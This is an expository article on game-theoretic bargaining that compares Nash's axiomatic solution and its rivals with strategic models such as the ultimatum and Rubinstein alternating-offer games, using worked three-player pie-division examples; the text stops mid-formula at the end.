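# Strategic and axiomatic models of multi-player bargaining, and the effect of proposer order

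## Two ways to model a negotiation

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies people who would all gain from some agreement but want different ones. Examples include a firm and a union bargaining over wages, and countries that must settle a common budget that each can veto. The formal theory goes back to John Nash's work in the early 1950s. In the 1980s, game theorists added time by modelling bargaining as a sequence of offers and refusals. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) present the main models of this kind, with detailed proofs, in *Bargaining and markets*.

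Three people can share a pie of size 1 if they all agree on how to divide it. If they don't, each gets nothing.

One way to model the negotiation is to ask which division has the right properties. The three players are in the same position, so a division that treats equals equally and wastes none of the pie gives each of them a third. Another way is to ask which division they will reach under particular rules of offer and reply. Suppose that player 1 may make a single proposal, which players 2 and 3 can only accept or reject. The players are then no longer in the same position, and player 1 ends up with the whole pie.

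An axiomatic model specifies properties, or axioms, that the outcome must satisfy and derives the outcome from them, with no order of moves. A strategic model specifies the moves of the negotiation and solves the resulting game. Game theorists also call the two approaches cooperative and noncooperative, but these names can mislead, since players in a cooperative model may be as selfish as those in a noncooperative one.

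### The bargaining problem

Both approaches start from the feasible payoffs, which are all the combinations of payoffs the players could bring about by agreeing, and the disagreement point, which is what each player gets if they never agree. If players care only about the size of their own slice of the pie, the feasible payoffs are all triples (x₁, x₂, x₃) of non-negative numbers that add up to at most 1, and the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0). This description leaves out pairs of players because two of them can produce nothing without the third. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, calls this a pure bargaining problem.

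Theorists measure payoffs in utility, a number for how much a person wants an outcome. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, based these numbers on choices between gambles. He imagined a Mr Smith facing a coin toss between a Buick and a Cadillac, and assumed that Mr Smith can rank this prospect against any other. If his rankings are consistent, one can assign utilities to outcomes so that the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if someone is indifferent between a quarter of the pie for certain and a coin toss for all or nothing, the square root of their share can serve as their utility, because √¼ is ½, which is also the average of 0 and 1. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as on a thermometer, so Nash could set everyone's utility at disagreement to zero.

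Economists before Nash, including Edgeworth and Hicks, thought theory could say little more than that rational people won't accept less than their disagreement payoff or leave any of the pie undivided. Every complete division of the pie meets both conditions, and on the older view, bargaining ability or psychology determined which one the players reached. Nash instead assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes, and he looked for a "solution", meaning the amount of satisfaction each should expect from the situation. A short list of axioms leaves only one candidate, the Nash bargaining solution, which is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over the disagreement point. If three players share a pie and care only about their slices, this solution gives each a third.

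### Offers, replies and empty threats

A strategic model needs a protocol, a rule for who proposes in each round and who must accept. The shortest protocol for three players is a one-round ultimatum. Player 1 proposes a division, which player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 accepts, player 3 then accepts or refuses. The division takes effect if both accept; otherwise, everyone gets nothing.

A player's strategy in such a game is a complete plan, with an action for each situation in which the player might have to move, including situations that the plan itself prevents. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weak test here because it allows empty threats. Suppose player 2 plans to refuse any share below 0.6, and player 3 plans to accept anything. Player 1 can then do no better than propose (0.4, 0.6, 0),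 and the three strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But if player 1 offered player 2 only 0.3, player 2 would do better to accept, since refusing would leave player 2 with nothing.

Subgame perfect equilibrium rules out threats that a player would not choose to carry out. It requires each player's plan to be the best choice from every point in the game onwards, whether or not play ever gets there. When the game has a last move, one can find these equilibria by working back from the end, a method called backward induction. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) solve the two-player ultimatum game this way in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, and their argument carries over to three players.

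Player 3 moves last and gets x₃ by accepting and 0 by refusing, so player 3 accepts any x₃ above zero. Player 2 can predict this. If x₂ and x₃ are both above zero, player 2 gets x₂ by accepting and 0 by refusing, and so accepts too. Player 1 can therefore predict that both will accept (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), and also (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). Player 1 can improve on any proposal that gives the others something by offering them smaller positive shares. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore (1, 0, 0), which both responders accept although they gain nothing by it.

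The prediction that responders get nothing depends partly on the assumption that the pie is infinitely divisible. When two players divide a fixed number of indivisible units, Osborne and Rubinstein find one equilibrium in which the proposer takes everything and another in which the responder would reject an offer of zero and gets one unit. By the same reasoning, a proposer dividing 100 coins with two responders gets at least 98.

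Most people don't behave like this. About 19,000 students have answered a question on Rubinstein's website about dividing an imaginary $100 with another person. About half proposed $50 each, and only about 11% offered the other person $0 or $1. Osborne and Rubinstein attribute this more to the assumed preferences than to the equilibrium concept, since some people like equal shares and many would reject a tiny offer as an insult. That seems right, because backward induction can be used with any preferences, but it means that (1, 0, 0) is a prediction about people who care only about their own share.

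The responders' timing also matters. If players 2 and 3 answer simultaneously, each can refuse simply because the other is refusing, since accepting alone would not change the outcome. They could both reject everything except an equal split, or everything except (0, 1, 0), and no player could gain by deviating alone at any point in the game. Every division is therefore a subgame perfect outcome. The same problem arises in voting models. Osborne shows in *Bargaining* (2025) that when a randomly drawn proposer puts an alternative to a majority vote, and the procedure repeats until something passes, every alternative is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium. Having the responders answer one after the other removes the problem from the one-round game.

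### When a refusal isn't the end

Most negotiations continue after a first refusal. A two-round model allows for this by having player 2 make a final proposal if anyone refuses player 1's. The second round is the ultimatum again with player 2 as proposer, so player 2 would take the whole pie. The value of that payoff in the first round depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the share of its value that a payoff keeps when it comes one round later. If δ is 0.9, player 2 can secure a payoff worth 0.9 today by refusing in the first round, while players 1 and 3 can expect nothing from a second round.

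These figures are the players' continuation values, meaning what each expects, valued today, if the current proposal fails. A responder accepts an offer equal to their continuation value, so player 1 proposes (0.1, 0.9, 0) and the others agree at once. Player 1 gains only the 0.1 that a delay would have destroyed, and would get nothing without discounting. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the matching result for two players who take turns proposing, without discounting, up to a fixed final round. The last proposer gets the whole pie, however many rounds come before.

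The 0.9 can also represent a risk of breakdown instead of impatience. Suppose that the players don't mind waiting, but that each refusal carries a 10% risk of ending the talks, in which case everyone gets the disagreement payoff. If that payoff is zero, a whole pie in the second round is still worth 0.9 today. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes this version of the model, in which 1 − p replaces δ and p is the probability of breakdown. The arithmetic hardly changes, but the shares now depend on how the players feel about risk and on their disagreement payoffs, which need not be zero, rather than on how they feel about time.

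If talks can go on forever, there is no last round from which to work back, and players might let their behaviour depend on every past offer. A stationary equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium in which they ignore past offers and behave the same way whenever the same situation recurs, so player 2 makes the same proposal in round 200 as in round 2. This makes many games much easier to solve, but it is a strong assumption about what people believe. Binmore and colleagues give the example of a player whose equilibrium plan is to offer a 50:50 split but who has so far always demanded 60:40. Under stationarity, the opponent still expects 50:50 next time. They found this hard to justify for two players, where the theory can do without the assumption. With three or more players, much of the theory depends on it.

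### Nash's two derivations

Nash was the first to try to connect the two kinds of model. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), he considered players who can discuss their options and make an enforceable agreement. He derived a solution by turning the steps of a negotiation into moves in a noncooperative game, and then derived the same solution from axioms.

In Nash's game, both players name a demand at the same moment. If the two demands are jointly feasible, each player gets what he or she asked for, and otherwise both get the disagreement payoff. Nash granted that no formal game can include every bargaining device, and his game needed some kind of umpire to hold the players to their demands. It also had too many equilibria. Any two demands that exactly use up the pie form one, because asking for more prevents a deal and asking for less leaves some of the pie unclaimed. To choose among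 them, Nash made the players slightly unsure of what was feasible.

Nash's device of making the size of the pie uncertain also works for three players. Let the size be random but almost certainly close to 1, and let P be the probability that it covers the sum of the demands. A player who demands x, and cares only about the size of the slice, expects x times P. Asking for a little more increases the slice if the pie covers the demands, but it also lowers P. The fall in P depends only on the total demanded, so it is the same whichever player asks for more. A player with a small demand loses less from that fall than a player with a large one, and will ask for more. The demands are stable only when all three are equal, and they approach a third each as the uncertainty shrinks.

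With other utility functions the condition for each player is

u(x) / u′(x) = (1 − F(S)) / f(S),

where u′ is the marginal utility of pie, S is the sum of the demands, and F and f are the distribution function and the density of the pie's size. The right-hand side is common to all players, so u/u′ has to be the same for all of them. That is also the condition for the largest product of utilities, which is why the game leads to the Nash solution. (There are still equilibria in which everyone asks for so much that agreement is impossible, and the argument sets those aside.)

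Nash thought it significant that his negotiation model and his axioms gave the same solution. He called the two approaches complementary and wrote that "each helps to justify and clarify the other." In what game theorists now call the Nash program, researchers take an axiomatic solution and look for a negotiation game whose equilibrium yields it. Binmore and colleagues describe the aim more practically as classifying the institutions in which people negotiate and finding a suitable bargaining solution for each class.

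A survey by Serrano counts roughly 69 papers in the Nash program from 2006 to 2020. Different bargaining rules lead to different solutions. In a game by Hervé Moulin, two players bid for the right to propose, and a player who refuses the proposal may get to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. The equilibrium is the solution of Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, a rival to the Nash solution that depends on the most each player could conceivably get. Researchers disagree about how much such results prove about a solution.

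Both kinds of model are useful in practice. Binmore and colleagues regard cooperative theory as in a sense "too general" and noncooperative theory as "too special". Hardly any real negotiation follows the exact procedure of a strategic model, and even a good model's answer may be too cumbersome to apply. An axiomatic solution is a simple formula that gives an outcome from the circumstances. But the axiomatic approach doesn't settle which formula suits the case, or what should count as the disagreement point when talks can fail in several ways. To answer those questions, one goes back to the strategic models.

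The axiomatic and strategic approaches don't obviously fit together. The Nash solution depends only on the feasible payoffs and the disagreement point, so it is the same whoever opens the talks. Every game of successive offers has a first mover, who in the ultimatum game gets everything. Nash's demand game avoids this problem because everyone moves at once, but few negotiations work that way. An ordinary exchange of offers can produce the Nash solution only if the effect of going first disappears. When two players alternate offers, it does, provided that the rounds follow each other quickly enough. Nash's axioms extend to any number of players, but no noncooperative model of n-person bargaining has become standard, as Rasmusen observes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (2020).

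## What the axioms determine, and what they leave out

Nash proved his theorem for two players, but the argument works for any number of players if each has a veto. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, supposes that Nash stopped at two because larger groups might form coalitions, which his model leaves out. Other axiomatic solutions, such as the core and the Shapley value, depend on what subgroups could achieve alone.

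Let S be the set of feasible utility combinations (u₁, …, uₙ), with everyone's utility at disagreement set to zero. Nash assumed that S is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible, because the players can always agree to a lottery. A solution is a rule f that picks one point, f(S), from every such set. Nash imposed four conditions on the rule:

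- Efficiency (or Pareto optimality): no feasible point gives some player more than f(S) does and nobody less.
- Symmetry: if S stays the same however one swaps the players around, f(S) gives them all the same utility.
- Scale invariance: if one multiplies a player's utilities by a positive number, that player's payoff in the solution changes by the same factor, so the physical agreement stays the same.
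- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the point the rule chose is still available, the rule still chooses it.

The only rule that meets all four axioms is to choose the point of S where the product u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ is largest. If the disagreement payoffs are d₁, …, dₙ instead of zero, the product is (u₁ − d₁) × … × (uₙ − dₙ).

Suppose three players split a pie of size 1. Players 1 and 2 have utilities equal to their slices, x₁ and x₂, while player 3 has utility √x₃ and so dislikes risk. The Nash division maximizes the product x₁x₂√x₃, or equivalently its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂ + ½ log x₃. The best slices are proportional to the coefficients 1, 1 and ½, which gives (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), with utilities of about (0.40, 0.40, 0.447).

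### The proof

It is easy to check that the product rule satisfies the four conditions, but harder to show that no other rule does. Vartiainen (2012) gives the argument for n players in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*.

We first divide each player's utility by what that player gets at the Nash point, so that the Nash point becomes (1, 1, …, 1). In the example, the new units are 0.40 for players 1 and 2 and 0.447 for player 3.

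In these units, the utilities at any feasible point sum to at most n. If they summed to more than n at some feasible point u, the players could move a small fraction ε of the way from (1, …, 1) towards u, since S is convex. The product of their utilities would then be about 1 + ε(u₁ + … + uₙ − n), which is above 1, the largest product available. In the example, the bound also follows directly. The size of the pie requires that 0.4U₁ + 0.4U₂ + 0.2U₃² be at most 1, where the U's are the new utilities. Since U₃² is at least 2U₃ − 1, the sum U₁ + U₂ + U₃ is at most 3.

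Now consider the larger set of all combinations of non-negative utilities that add up to at most n. The players have identical positions in this set, so symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose (1, …, 1). The original set is a subset that still contains (1, …, 1), so by independence the rule must choose it there too. Scale invariance then lets us convert back to the old units, which completes the proof.

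The larger set includes payoffs the players cannot reach, such as three units for player 1 and nothing for the others. Even the whole pie is worth only 2.5 units to player 1. The independence axiom allows the proof to infer the outcome of the actual negotiation from the outcome of a hypothetical one over the larger set.

The efficiency axiom is less essential. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that a simpler condition, that everyone gains something, can replace it. Neither condition implies the other. For example, giving one player the whole pie is efficient, but the others gain nothing. Suppose a rule gave three players 0.3 each of an ordinary pie and wasted the rest. If everyone's utilities shrink by a tenth, the smaller problem still contains (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), so independence requires the rule to choose that point again. But scale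 invariance requires it to choose (0.27, 0.27, 0.27). The same contradiction arises for any other wasteful choice that gives everyone something.

### The dispute over independence

Suppose three players who care only about their own slices would split a pie equally, and a law then limits player 3 to a third of it. The equal split is still legal, so by the independence axiom it remains the solution. Player 3 now gets the most the law allows, while players 1 and 2 gain nothing from the restriction, even though each could still legally get the whole pie.

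Luce and Raiffa made an objection of this kind in 1957, and Thomson's *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022) reports that Nash had expressed misgivings in 1953. Thomson prefers to call the axiom "contraction independence", a name that doesn't assume the removed options were irrelevant.

Nash defended independence of irrelevant alternatives by arguing that if rational people agree that some bargain is fair, they should be willing to agree not to pursue some of the others. They would then have fewer possible bargains, but the same one would still be fair. This is persuasive when the players restrict themselves, but less so when a law restricts them, because the law may weaken one player's position. Whether a player's unrealistic hopes affect the outcome depends on how the bargaining proceeds, which the axioms don't describe.

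Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a different solution for two players by replacing independence with a condition called individual monotonicity. If the set of options grows and the best payoffs the other players could hope for stay the same, the remaining player should not lose. Their solution gives all players the same fraction of the best payoff each could get without pushing anyone below disagreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible. With the law in place, the best payoffs are 1, 1 and ⅓, so the solution is (3/7, 3/7, 1/7). The law reduces player 3's share by more than half, from ⅓ to 1/7.

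In the square-root example, everyone's best payoff is 1, so the three utilities must be equal. If each is t, the slices are t, t and t², and 2t + t² = 1 gives t = √2 − 1. The division is about (0.414, 0.414, 0.172). Player 3 gets less than under the Nash solution because a small slice is enough to make that player's utility equal to the others'.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky formula extends to three players, but the theorem does not. Suppose players 1 and 2 have to divide a pie, and player 3 gets a benefit worth 1 from any division they agree on. If players can discard utility, the feasible points are those where u₁ + u₂ is at most 1 and u₃ is at most 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is (½, ½, ½), so player 3 has to discard half the benefit even though this helps neither of the others.

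Roth (1979), in *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games*, proves that no other formula can avoid this difficulty. Suppose the options expand so that the players can reach any combination of payoffs that adds up to at most 2 and gives nobody more than 1. Everyone's best payoff is still 1. Any efficient rule gives player 3 the full 1 in the old problem, but any rule that is both efficient and symmetric gives everyone ⅔ in the new one. Player 3 therefore loses when the options expand, which violates monotonicity. The Nash solution, for example, moves from (½, ½, 1) to (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). That seems a reasonable description of bargaining, since players 1 and 2 can now ask player 3 for a concession that benefits them.

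Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015), in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*, show that efficiency and monotonicity conflict for three or more players even without symmetry. When players divide an ordinary pie, however, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is efficient for any number of players, because whatever one player gives up can go to another.

### Equal gains, and what a utility scale means

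The egalitarian solution gives everyone the same gain over disagreement and makes that gain as large as possible. It comes from Kalai (1977), *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. Kıbrıs (2008), *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out its axioms, which include a much stronger monotonicity condition, under which adding options never hurts anyone. Meeting this condition requires giving up scale invariance and accepting a weaker kind of efficiency, which rules out an agreement only if another would make everyone better off.

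When every player's best payoff is 1, as in the example, equal fractions of the best payoff are also equal gains, so the egalitarian solution also gives (0.414, 0.414, 0.172). The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions differ if player 1's utility doubles to 2x₁. The Nash product then doubles everywhere, so its maximum stays at the same division. Player 1's best payoff also doubles, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky fractions don't change. But the egalitarian division must now satisfy 2x₁ = x₂ = √x₃. If the common value is t, then t/2 + t + t² = 1, which gives t = ½ and slices of (0.25, 0.50, 0.25).

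| Solution | Utilities x₁, x₂, √x₃ | Utilities 2x₁, x₂, √x₃ | Nash axiom it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | none |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (0.414, 0.414, 0.172) | (0.414, 0.414, 0.172) | independence |
| Egalitarian | (0.414, 0.414, 0.172) | (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) | scale invariance |

(With three or more players, the last two solutions can also be inefficient in problems like Roth's.)

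Whether the egalitarian division should change depends on what the doubling means. If utilities only describe choices between gambles, as in Nash's theory, then x₁ and 2x₁ represent the same preferences, and the division should stay the same. If they measure how much good a slice does someone, player 1 now benefits twice as much from each slice and needs less pie to be as well off as the others, which an arbitrator might want to take into account. The egalitarian solution is harder to defend as a prediction of how people bargain, a criticism Vartiainen makes.

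The leximin solution avoids this inefficiency by first making the worst-off player as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on. If the three players' payoffs have separate limits of 1, 2 and 3, equal gains give (1, 1, 1), although players 2 and 3 could get more without anyone getting less. Leximin gives (1, 2, 3). However, Lensberg points out that leximin is not continuous. In some almost identical problems it chooses a point close to (1, 1, 1), which makes it awkward to apply to imperfect data.

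### Weights

Nash described symmetry as expressing equal bargaining skill. Without it, the other axioms allow a whole family of rules, the weighted Nash solutions, which maximise

u₁^α₁ × u₂^α₂ × … × uₙ^αₙ,

where αᵢ is player i's bargaining weight. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so one can make them add up to 1. If players who care only about their slices then share an ordinary pie, each player's slice is equal to that player's weight.

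The proof changes only slightly. Suppose the players would divide an ordinary pie as (w₁, …, wₙ), with every share positive. In any other problem, we can rescale the utilities so that the weighted Nash point with these weights becomes (w₁, …, wₙ). The feasible set then lies inside the ordinary pie, the set of points whose coordinates add up to at most 1. By independence, the two problems must have the same solution.

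If we know how a particular group would divide an ordinary pie, the three remaining axioms determine what it would do in all other problems where every player has a veto. But they don't determine how it would divide the pie. Equal weights satisfy them, and so do weights of 0.9 for one player and 0.05 for each of the other two.

One also can't always infer the weights from an agreement. In the square-root example, weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 2 lead to three equal slices, but equal weights do too when all three players have linear utility. Someone who sees only the slices can't tell whether player 3 is risk-neutral with the same weight as the others or risk-averse with twice their weight.

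Weighted solutions go back to Harsanyi and Selten in 1972, according to Anbarci and Sun. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) connects unequal weights with the number of people on each side. Suppose that two of three players always receive the same payoff u, as a couple bargaining over a house might, and the third receives v. The ordinary three-player Nash product is u²v, which is also a two-player Nash product in which one side has twice the weight of the other. If u + v = 1, maximizing this product gives u = ⅔. In strategic models, weights can come from the players' patience or their chances of making the next proposal.

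### Would any subgroup reopen the deal?

Lensberg derives the Nash solution without the independence axiom. He illustrates his main axiom with a bricklayer, a carpenter and a painter who are offered a fixed sum to build a house. An arbitrator suggests how to share the money, and they all agree. The bricklayer does the first part of the work, takes the agreed payment and leaves. The carpenter then refuses to start without a larger share of what is left. If the arbitrator sides with the carpenter, the painter has good reason to complain, because the same arbitrator has given two different answers.

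Multilateral stability rules this out. It requires that if some members' payoffs are fixed at their levels in the whole group's solution, the solution to the smaller problem the others face gives them the payoffs they already had. John Harsanyi had used the version for pairs in 1959 to show that if every pair uses the Nash solution, a continuous rule must give the Nash solution for larger groups too.

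The Nash division in the square-root example passes the test. If player 3 leaves with 0.20, the other two split the remaining 0.80 equally. If player 1 leaves with 0.40, players 2 and 3 have 0.60 to share, and x₂√x₃ is largest at x₂ = 0.40 and x₃ = 0.20.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky division fails it. When player 1 leaves with 0.414, the other two have 0.586 to share. Their best payoffs are now 0.586 and √0.586, and giving each the same fraction of their best payoff leaves player 2 with a slice of about 0.362 and player 3 with about 0.224. Player 3 had agreed to 0.172 and would want to renegotiate.

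Lensberg proves that the Nash solution is the only one that satisfies efficiency, scale invariance, multilateral stability and anonymity, a slightly stronger form of symmetry under which the players' names don't matter. The key step is to add players. Take two people whose Nash point is (a, a), and suppose the edge of their feasible set is a straight line near that point. Place them in a ring with many others, and let each pair of neighbours have the same options as the original pair while everyone else gets a. Allow lotteries between all these arrangements. Everyone now has the same position, so by anonymity and efficiency each player gets a. Fixing the added players' payoffs at a recovers the original problem, so by stability its solution is (a, a).

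The shorter the straight stretch, the more extra players this requires, so the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of potential players. For a finite number, Lensberg constructs another rule that meets all four conditions, but its outcomes jump abruptly between similar problems. If the rule must also be continuous, three potential players are enough, and stability is needed only for pairs.

Lensberg finds stability more appealing than independence because it concerns what individuals would accept, not what a group would choose if it were a single rational person. But stability doesn't remove the objection about the law that limits player 3. Lensberg shows that any efficient, continuous rule that is stable for pairs must maximise a sum of increasing functions, one for each player's utility. Such a rule satisfies independence, because removing other outcomes doesn't change which one has the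 highest sum. Anyone who thinks the law should leave player 3 worse off therefore has to reject stability, continuity or efficiency.

### Fairness, lotteries and the limits of utility

Some theorists defend independence as a principle for arbitrators, even if it describes bargaining badly. Others think it has nothing to do with fairness. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, agrees that the axiom is unrelated to fairness but argues that the Nash solution is fair for another reason. He uses a test from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. An outcome fails the test if another feasible outcome would give everyone more after some swap of payoffs among the players. For example, payoffs of (3, 6) fail if (7, 4) is feasible, because swapping the latter gives (4, 7), which is more for both players.

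The test compares one person's utility with another's, and an arbitrator usually doesn't know the right scales. Mariotti shows that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that passes whatever the true scales are. It passes because swapping payoffs leaves their product unchanged, so any outcome that beat the Nash outcome after a swap would also have a larger product. He proves this for two players and extends it to any number. This is a good reply to the claim that the Nash solution has no ethical basis, but only for those who think such comparisons are meaningful.

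Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, makes a different objection to the Nash solution. If three people want one indivisible object, the Nash solution gives each a one-in-three chance of it. An arbitrator who follows the usual rules of rational choice under uncertainty can't strictly prefer this lottery to all three of its possible results, because a lottery's value is an average of the values of its prizes. Many people would say that the lottery is fairer and reject those rules. Peitler answers that they are probably thinking of a public draw, which, unlike a secret one, shows respect for the losers and restrains a biased arbitrator.

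For any number of players, Peitler's axioms lead to the relative utilitarian solution, which sets each player's best payoff to 1 and maximises the sum of payoffs. In the square-root example, the solution maximises x₁ + x₂ + √x₃, which gives player 3 a quarter of the pie. Players 1 and 2 can divide the other three quarters in any way, because every division gives the same sum. If all three players have linear utility, every complete division of the pie is a solution. Peitler regards tie-breaking as a separate matter, to settle after applying the main principles. But this leaves the division of an ordinary pie undetermined, as it was in bargaining theory before Nash.

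All these solutions assume that only the players' utilities matter, which Kıbrıs notes John Roemer and others have criticised. Imagine three farmers dividing a field. The first two harvest in proportion to the land they get, the third harvests the square root of the area, and all three are risk-neutral. Their feasible utilities are the same as those of the three people sharing the pie, so the Nash solution gives the third farmer a fifth of the field. The theory therefore treats a difference in farming methods the same way as a dislike of risk, though one might think an arbitrator should distinguish between them.

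If the aim is to predict what people will do, it is reasonable to assume that players who care only about their payoffs, and have the same payoffs available, have the same reasons to accept or refuse, provided the procedure is also the same. The procedure determines whether attitudes to risk or to delay matter, and one has to know which before deciding what utilities to put into the formula.

Utilities are also easier to misstate than the size of a pie. If player 3 could pass as risk-neutral, the Nash division would change from (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) to a third each. Kıbrıs describes a similar result by Crawford and Varian for two players dividing a single good under the Nash rule. Each player does best to claim as little risk aversion as possible, whatever the other does, and they end up with equal halves.

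Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that, with two players, any bargaining rule based only on each player's ranking of the outcomes, ignoring attitudes to risk, either gives one player everything or always chooses disagreement.

With three players, it becomes possible for a solution to depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes. The Shapley–Shubik solution does this. It starts from the three payoffs such that any two players could have theirs while the third gets nothing. For a pie, these are half each. Three halves exceed the whole pie, so the next step finds payoffs such that any two players could have theirs while the third keeps a half. These are a quarter each. Repeating the step gives ⅜, then 5/16, and the payoffs converge to a third each. The result is the same whether player 3's utility is x₃ or √x₃, since both rank the slices in the same order. Thomson reports that the solution is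 efficient and anonymous, and that Kıbrıs later derived it from axioms that include a version of independence.

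## Two players: where the first-mover advantage comes from

Nash's axioms do not refer to time, and without symmetry they do not determine the bargaining weights. Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) analysed a two-player game in which the cost of waiting determines the shares.

Player 1 proposes a division of the pie, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, a round passes and player 2 makes the next proposal. They alternate proposals until one is accepted, with no limit on the number of rounds. The players' discount factors are δ₁ and δ₂. If they never agree, both get nothing.

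Without a last round there is nowhere to start working backwards, but the game looks the same every time player 1 proposes. Suppose, then, that player 1 always proposes to keep x and player 2 always proposes to keep y. If player 2 refuses today, player 2 will keep y in the next round, which is worth δ₂y now. Player 1 has no reason to offer more than that, and player 2 would refuse less. The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes, so

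1 − x = δ₂y and 1 − y = δ₁x.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

Player 2 accepts this proposal at once. If δ₁ is 0.9 and δ₂ is 0.8, player 1 gets 0.714. If player 2 proposed first instead, player 1 would get 0.643. In this example, being the more patient player matters more than going first.

### Why no other division survives

Every division of the pie is a Nash equilibrium of this game. For example, both players could insist on (0.7, 0.3) in every round, whatever has happened. Ray (2006) explains in *Binding Agreements I* that such a plan relies on an empty threat. With a discount factor of 0.9, player 2's 0.3 in the next round is worth only 0.27 today, so player 2 should accept an offer of 0.28, even though the plan is to refuse it.

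Avner Shaked and John Sutton found a short proof that there are no other subgame perfect equilibria, even ones in which behaviour depends on past offers. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. Nobody can get more than the whole pie, so a responder can't expect more than 0.9 from refusing and will accept any offer above that. A proposer can therefore secure about 0.1. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer, so refusing is worth at least 0.09, and today's proposer can get at most 0.91. We can repeat the argument with 0.91 in place of 1. The responder accepts anything above 0.819, so the proposer gets at least 0.181 and, by the next step, at most 0.837.

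Each pass reduces the range of possible shares to 81% of its previous width, so the range converges to 1/1.9, or about 0.526. The proposer doesn't gain by deliberately making an unacceptable offer, because the responder can still get as much in the next round, from a smaller pie.

The players in this equilibrium ignore past offers, but the proof doesn't assume this. It does need a single responder who gains the right to propose by refusing, and it fails with three or more players. It can also fail with two players if they can only divide a dollar into whole cents. Binmore and colleagues point out that every division is then an equilibrium outcome when both discount factors are above 0.99, because a delay costs less than a cent. They think people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than short delays, in which case the theorem is still a good guide. In *Perfect Equilibria in a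 Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let the players' payoffs during disagreement depend on a further game between them, and found that this can also produce several equilibria.

### The cost of one round's delay

If both players have the discount factor δ, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + δ) and the responder gets δ/(1 + δ).

| Discount factor | First proposer | Responder | Value lost if the first offer fails |
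|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.5025 | 0.4975 | 0.01 |

In the middle row, if player 2 refuses the first offer, the pie will be worth 0.9 in today's terms. Player 2, as the new proposer, will get 0.474 and player 1 will get 0.426. Agreeing today saves the remaining 0.1. Player 1 offers player 2 the same 0.474 that refusing would bring and keeps the whole 0.1, which raises player 1's share from 0.426 to 0.526. The first proposer's advantage therefore comes from keeping what delay would have wasted, and it is very small when a round's delay barely shrinks the pie.

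The responder's share comes from the right to make the next offer. If player 1 made all the offers, player 2 could gain nothing by refusing, since player 1 would also make the next offer. Player 1 would then get the whole pie, however patient player 2 was.

The form of the delay cost also matters. Rubinstein considered players who lose a fixed amount of money with each round, c₁ for player 1 and c₂ for player 2, rather than a fraction of their share. If c₁ is smaller than c₂, player 1 gets everything. If c₁ is larger, player 1 gets only c₂, because player 2 could take the whole pie one round later. If the pie is a dollar and the costs are 1 and 2 cents, player 1 gets the whole dollar when player 1 has the lower cost and 1 cent when player 2 does.

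The indifference conditions show why the outcome is so extreme. With fixed costs they become 1 − x = y − c₂ and 1 − y = x − c₁, which would require x + y to equal both 1 + c₂ and 1 + c₁. No interior division can satisfy them unless the costs are equal, and then many divisions do. Binmore and colleagues add that if the common cost is no more than a third of the pie, in some equilibria the players refuse offers before they agree, even though both know everything about the game. The example shows that the theorem's moderate division depends heavily on proportional discounting, though I would not expect a one-cent difference in costs to decide a real negotiation.

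### Faster offers and the Nash solution

A player who has just refused an offer has no reason to wait before making a counteroffer, so the interval between offers should be short. If the interval is Δ years and the players' annual discount rates are r₁ and r₂, their discount factors are δ₁ = e^(−r₁Δ) and δ₂ = e^(−r₂Δ). Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, show that the equilibrium approaches a Nash solution as the interval shrinks. When the players care only about their slices, player 1's share approaches r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

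Suppose player 1's discount rate is 5% a year and player 2's is 10%. With a year between offers, player 1 gets 0.683 of the surplus by going first and 0.650 by going second. With a month between offers, the figures are 0.668 and 0.665. As the time between offers approaches zero, the first-mover advantage disappears, and player 1 gets ⅔ and player 2 gets ⅓. Player 1 still gets more because the limiting shares depend on the ratio of the two discount rates, which favors the more patient player.

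The link to Nash's product comes from the indifference conditions. Moving from player 1's proposal to player 2's multiplies player 1's utility by δ₁ and divides player 2's utility by δ₂. If the discount factors are equal, the product of the utilities stays the same. The two proposals therefore lie on either side of the point where the product is largest, and as the interval shrinks they both converge on that point. If the rates differ, the quantity that stays the same is

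u₁^(1/r₁) × u₂^(1/r₂),

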